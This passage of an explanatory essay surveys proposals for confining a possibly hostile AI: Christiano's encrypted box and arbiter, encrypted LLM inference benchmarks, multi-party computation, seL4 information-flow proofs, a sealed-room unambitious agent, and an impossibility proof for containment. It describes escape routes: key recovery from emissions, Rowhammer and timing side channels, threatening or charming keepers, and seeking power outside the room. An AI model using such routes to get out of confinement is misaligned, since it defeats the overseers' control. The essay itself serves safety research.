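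A commenter on the post suggested that an AI with the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, could get around this by encrypting random messages until one came out as a pattern it wanted in the hardware. Christiano replied that each encryption uses fresh random numbers, and that if the keepers hide these from the AI, it can't predict what its own data looks like in encrypted form.

### The key, the output and the mathematics

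Encryption doesn't protect the machine that holds the key. That machine is an ordinary computer with stray emissions, and Christiano accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from them. For the "exceptionally paranoid" he suggests handling the key on a quantum computer. Keepers can also put that machine far from the one running the AI, and destroy the AI before they decrypt anything.

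The keepers have to decrypt something eventually, or the box is useless. In Christiano's scheme, the AI writes an encrypted answer and the keepers then destroy the AI. A checking program, which he calls the arbiter, examines the answer while it is still encrypted, and the keepers decrypt a single bit showing whether the answer passed. They decrypt more only if it did. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter its owner controls.

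Christiano's original example was an AI that designs a second, provably friendly AI. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the proof techniques he had in mind would not work on a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point, but said the quarantine was sound. He suggested easier tests, such as checking whether a short program correctly predicts some physical data. If a question had several right answers, the AI would still have some influence because it could choose among them.

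Another commenter proposed running several arbiters. If each has a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the AI could fool two of them only a quarter of the time. A skeptic asked how anyone could know that the flaws were independent, the same problem as with the 40 unlisted channels in the first section.

The keepers are another weakness. A curious keeper might decrypt a rejected answer, so Christiano hoped cryptographers could create a restricted key that opens only approved answers. Some commenters also worried that people would give in to threats they only imagined the AI making, such as a threat to simulate and torture people inside the box. No barrier can block an imagined threat, because nothing has to leave the box. Christiano replied that this danger begins once the AI's code exists.

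The last assumption is that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) notes that nobody has proved this, and a proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. If someone finds a fast way to solve the problem, the emissions could carry a readable message to anyone who has that method. A confined AI that found the method would still have to learn which encrypted numbers it was running on before it could steer the hardware.

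### How slow is it?

In 2010, Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower than normal, and thought a concerted effort could cut that to about a hundred times. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. *FHECore* (2026) puts it at 100 to 100,000 times even for simple functions, and a 2026 IEEE Spectrum report, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, gives a figure of thousands to tens of thousands.

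Researchers can now run small language models on encrypted text. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion adjustable weights, processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or pieces of words. *Cachemir* (2026) measured how long the same model takes to generate one token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) used the much smaller GPT-2 small but also kept the choice of each token encrypted.

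| Work | What ran under encryption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens, on one H100 chip | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | The same, on eight H100 chips | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens, on one H100 chip | 366.4 seconds |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B, generating one token | 1.61 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, generating and choosing one token, on one H100 chip | 544 seconds |

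Reading the prompt in the first row takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 might do in 10 milliseconds without encryption. Encryption would then slow the work about 9,000-fold. At a 10,000-fold slowdown, an hour's work would take nearly 14 months.

The system in the last row comes closest to what a box needs. Kanpak and Unat explain that earlier systems must go back to the user, who holds the key, for every token they generate. A confined AI running on one of those systems would send a message out of the box with each token. Keeping everything encrypted until the end is slower. At this rate, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, would need about 16 hours to read a prompt and write 100 tokens.

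These systems also solve a slightly different problem, hiding a user's data from the company that runs the model. Fan and colleagues leave the model's weights unencrypted. In such a box, nothing the AI worked out from its prompt could affect the emissions, but a pattern fixed in the weights during training could. Christiano's version also encrypts the program, which would take still more computing.

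Specialized chips may reduce the slowdown from computing on encrypted data. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that an Intel chip performed seven key operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a conventional processor. Both were working on encrypted data, so the result doesn't show that encrypted computing is now as fast as unencrypted computing. *FHE Can't Save Us* allows that breakthroughs might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of 10 to 100, but doubts that any company would accept even a tenfold increase in training costs. It adds that whoever held the keys to a confined superintelligence would have a dangerous amount of power.

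### Splitting the program among several machines

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* recommends secure multi-party computation, which divides the secret among several machines. Suppose the secret is 5 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. Three machines get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One value fits every possible secret, but any two determine the line and so reveal the 5.

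The machines can add secrets without learning them. If a second secret, 2, is split as 6, 10 and 14, each machine adds its own two numbers, which gives 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line 7 + 7x, whose value at x = 0 is 7, the sum of the secrets. The machines can also multiply secrets, but they have to exchange messages to do it. Real systems use a finite number system in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power an observer has.

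This approach removes the need to assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. A demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, ran only about three times slower than normal. Language models are a harder test because, as Fan and colleagues note, such protocols have to send large volumes of data between the machines, which is one of their main sources of overhead.

Splitting the secret across machines also makes physical leaks matter again. Any two of the machines together hold the whole secret, so the keepers have to assume that nothing outside picks up the emissions of both and combines them correctly. That would be hard for an accidental receiver to do, but a homomorphic box doesn't depend on this assumption.

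### A proof about an operating system

An operating system's kernel divides memory and processor time among programs. In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel stops information from passing between programs unless its configuration allows it. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step.

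Such a proof compares two copies of a machine that are identical except for a secret held by program A. At the start, everything program B can observe is the same in both copies. If no possible step can make B's observations differ between the copies, they will never differ, however long the machines run and whatever A does.

The proof does not require anyone to list the possible leaks. If a leak ran through anything in the model, the researchers would find a step they could not prove, and Murray's team did have to modify the kernel to complete the proof. The result also holds for every program that could run on the kernel, including one much smarter than the people who wrote it.

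But the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the kernel's assembly code all worked correctly. Rowhammer violates the hardware assumption by letting a program change memory it has no permission to write. The proof also left out timing, so it did not rule out leaks like the one Spectre uses.

Qian Ge and colleagues (2019) later worked on that gap in *Time Protection*. They changed seL4 to clear or divide the caches when it switches between programs, and to make each switch last a fixed time. Some processors had internal state that the kernel could not clear, so complete protection needed hardware support, which other researchers later added to an open processor design. Robert Sison and colleagues (2023) then proved that the approach prevents timing leaks in a simplified model of an operating system.

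Researchers added timing to the proofs because they already knew that programs could leak information through it. A proof can therefore close routes that nobody has listed, but only if those routes run through parts of the machine that somebody has described.

### Provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend this kind of guarantee to advanced AI and the hardware it runs on. People would write down what a system must never do. A powerful AI would then produce the system and a proof that it meets the requirement. A small, simple program would check the proof, and the hardware would run only systems with a valid one.

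The best argument for relying on proof is that intelligence doesn't help anyone get around a correct one. Finding a proof may take a superintelligence, but a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm that each step follows, and nobody can make a false theorem true. This would avoid the main drawback of limiting a system to answers that humans can check, because people could use work they could not have done themselves.

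The main objection is that a theorem is about a description of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. For example, one could correctly prove from the logic diagram of Thompson's tone discriminator that the circuit can't register how long its input stays high, but the real chip did register it.

Tegmark and Omohundro intend to include physics in the proofs, and they could reduce the problem by assuming less. A builder doesn't need an exact model of every transistor to know that a machine can't steadily emit more power than it draws. If inspectors have measured how much a wall weakens each frequency, a proof could combine those measurements with the power drawn to limit how much power can get through. Such a proof relies on a few measurable quantities instead of a complete description of the chip, but someone still has to measure them correctly.

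### An agent with no reason to leave

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter try to remove the motive for escape. Their agent works in episodes of fixed length and maximizes only the reward it collects in the current one. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, reads its output and enters the rewards, and opening the door ends the episode.

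Any effect the agent had on the outside world would therefore come too late to change its reward. It might try to charm the operator into giving it a higher score, but persuading the operator to help it seize power would earn it no reward before the episode ended. This works only if the room prevents the agent's influence on the outside world from benefiting it during the episode.

The agent also has to understand its situation correctly. It learns from past experience how rewards arise, and two theories might fit that experience equally well. The reward could be whatever the operator types, or it could be whatever the records show later, after somebody outside could have altered them. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to seek power outside. Cohen and colleagues give less weight to theories that need more memory, and assume that a theory of the outside world needs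 more than a theory of the room. Their guarantee applies in the long run, and to an idealized algorithm that would be far too slow to use.

In an online discussion of the room, a defender of the design described a glass chamber for the operator, surrounded by a vacuum. The computer and its power supply would sit in a concrete wall around that, with a second vacuum and a Faraday cage outside. The operator would enter data by blocking laser beams. A critic called the engineering thorough but still wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, because of unknown channels. Even a channel that no person was listening to might push matter around or connect to another channel.

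The defender conceded that last point but thought it extremely likely that a computer with a limited energy supply had no other way to send information out. The critic replied that any proof of this would hold only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligence might understand physics better than we do. Carroll's argument reasonably answers the worry about physics, but it doesn't show that a particular room is built the way its designers think.

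In this design, the agent has no wish to leave because the room is secure. This counters the critic's further argument that the room needn't be secure if the agent doesn't want to leave, and the agent needn't be safe if it can't. If the agent could reach people outside and have them change its reward before the episode ended, it would have a reason to leave. The guarantee therefore depends on there being no route out and back within one episode. A leak that runs only outward is less serious here than in other boxes, because the agent gains nothing by using it.

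### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single method can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The new proof shows that a perfect harm detector would be such a method:

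1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and does no harm if T runs forever.
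4. Ask Harm about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

The paper defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to compute Harm, the function that determines whether the machine would do harm. The paper concludes that containment is incomputable because Harm is incomputable.

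The proof is correct, but it is about a method that has to work for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. The published version of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* acknowledges that its result rules out only a single algorithm that works in every case, and that approximate methods with a small error rate remain possible. The 2016 preprint omits this qualification.

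The definition is also stricter than most keepers would require, because they must let every harmless action through, whereas a concrete bunker blocks harmless and harmful actions alike. Keepers who accept some unnecessary blocking can use a test that rejects anything it cannot prove safe. Such a test sometimes rejects a harmless program, which is consistent with the theorem.

The proof even relies on a form of confinement. Step 3 requires that running T do no harm in itself, which the paper justifies by saying that a Turing machine, the idealized computer in the proof, "is isolated from the external world". The paper also assumes that a superintelligent machine can perform a harmful operation, which a box is meant to prevent.

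The paper dismisses formal verification, the technique behind the seL4 proof, because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs. But Murray's team verified the kernel and left the programs running on it unrestricted. The kernel can keep a program from reading another program's memory even if the program's behavior is impossible to predict in general, and a shielded wall likewise works without such predictions.

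The theorem matters more when keepers must decide whether to release a system or act on its advice. No perfect general test of harm exists, so Christiano's arbiter would have to handle a narrower question or reject some good answers.

The preprint's comparison to busy beavers shows how an undecidable problem can have solvable cases. A busy beaver is, roughly, the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. The preprint reported that among machines with five states, the champion stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case is much harder. One six-state machine, found in 2010, runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.
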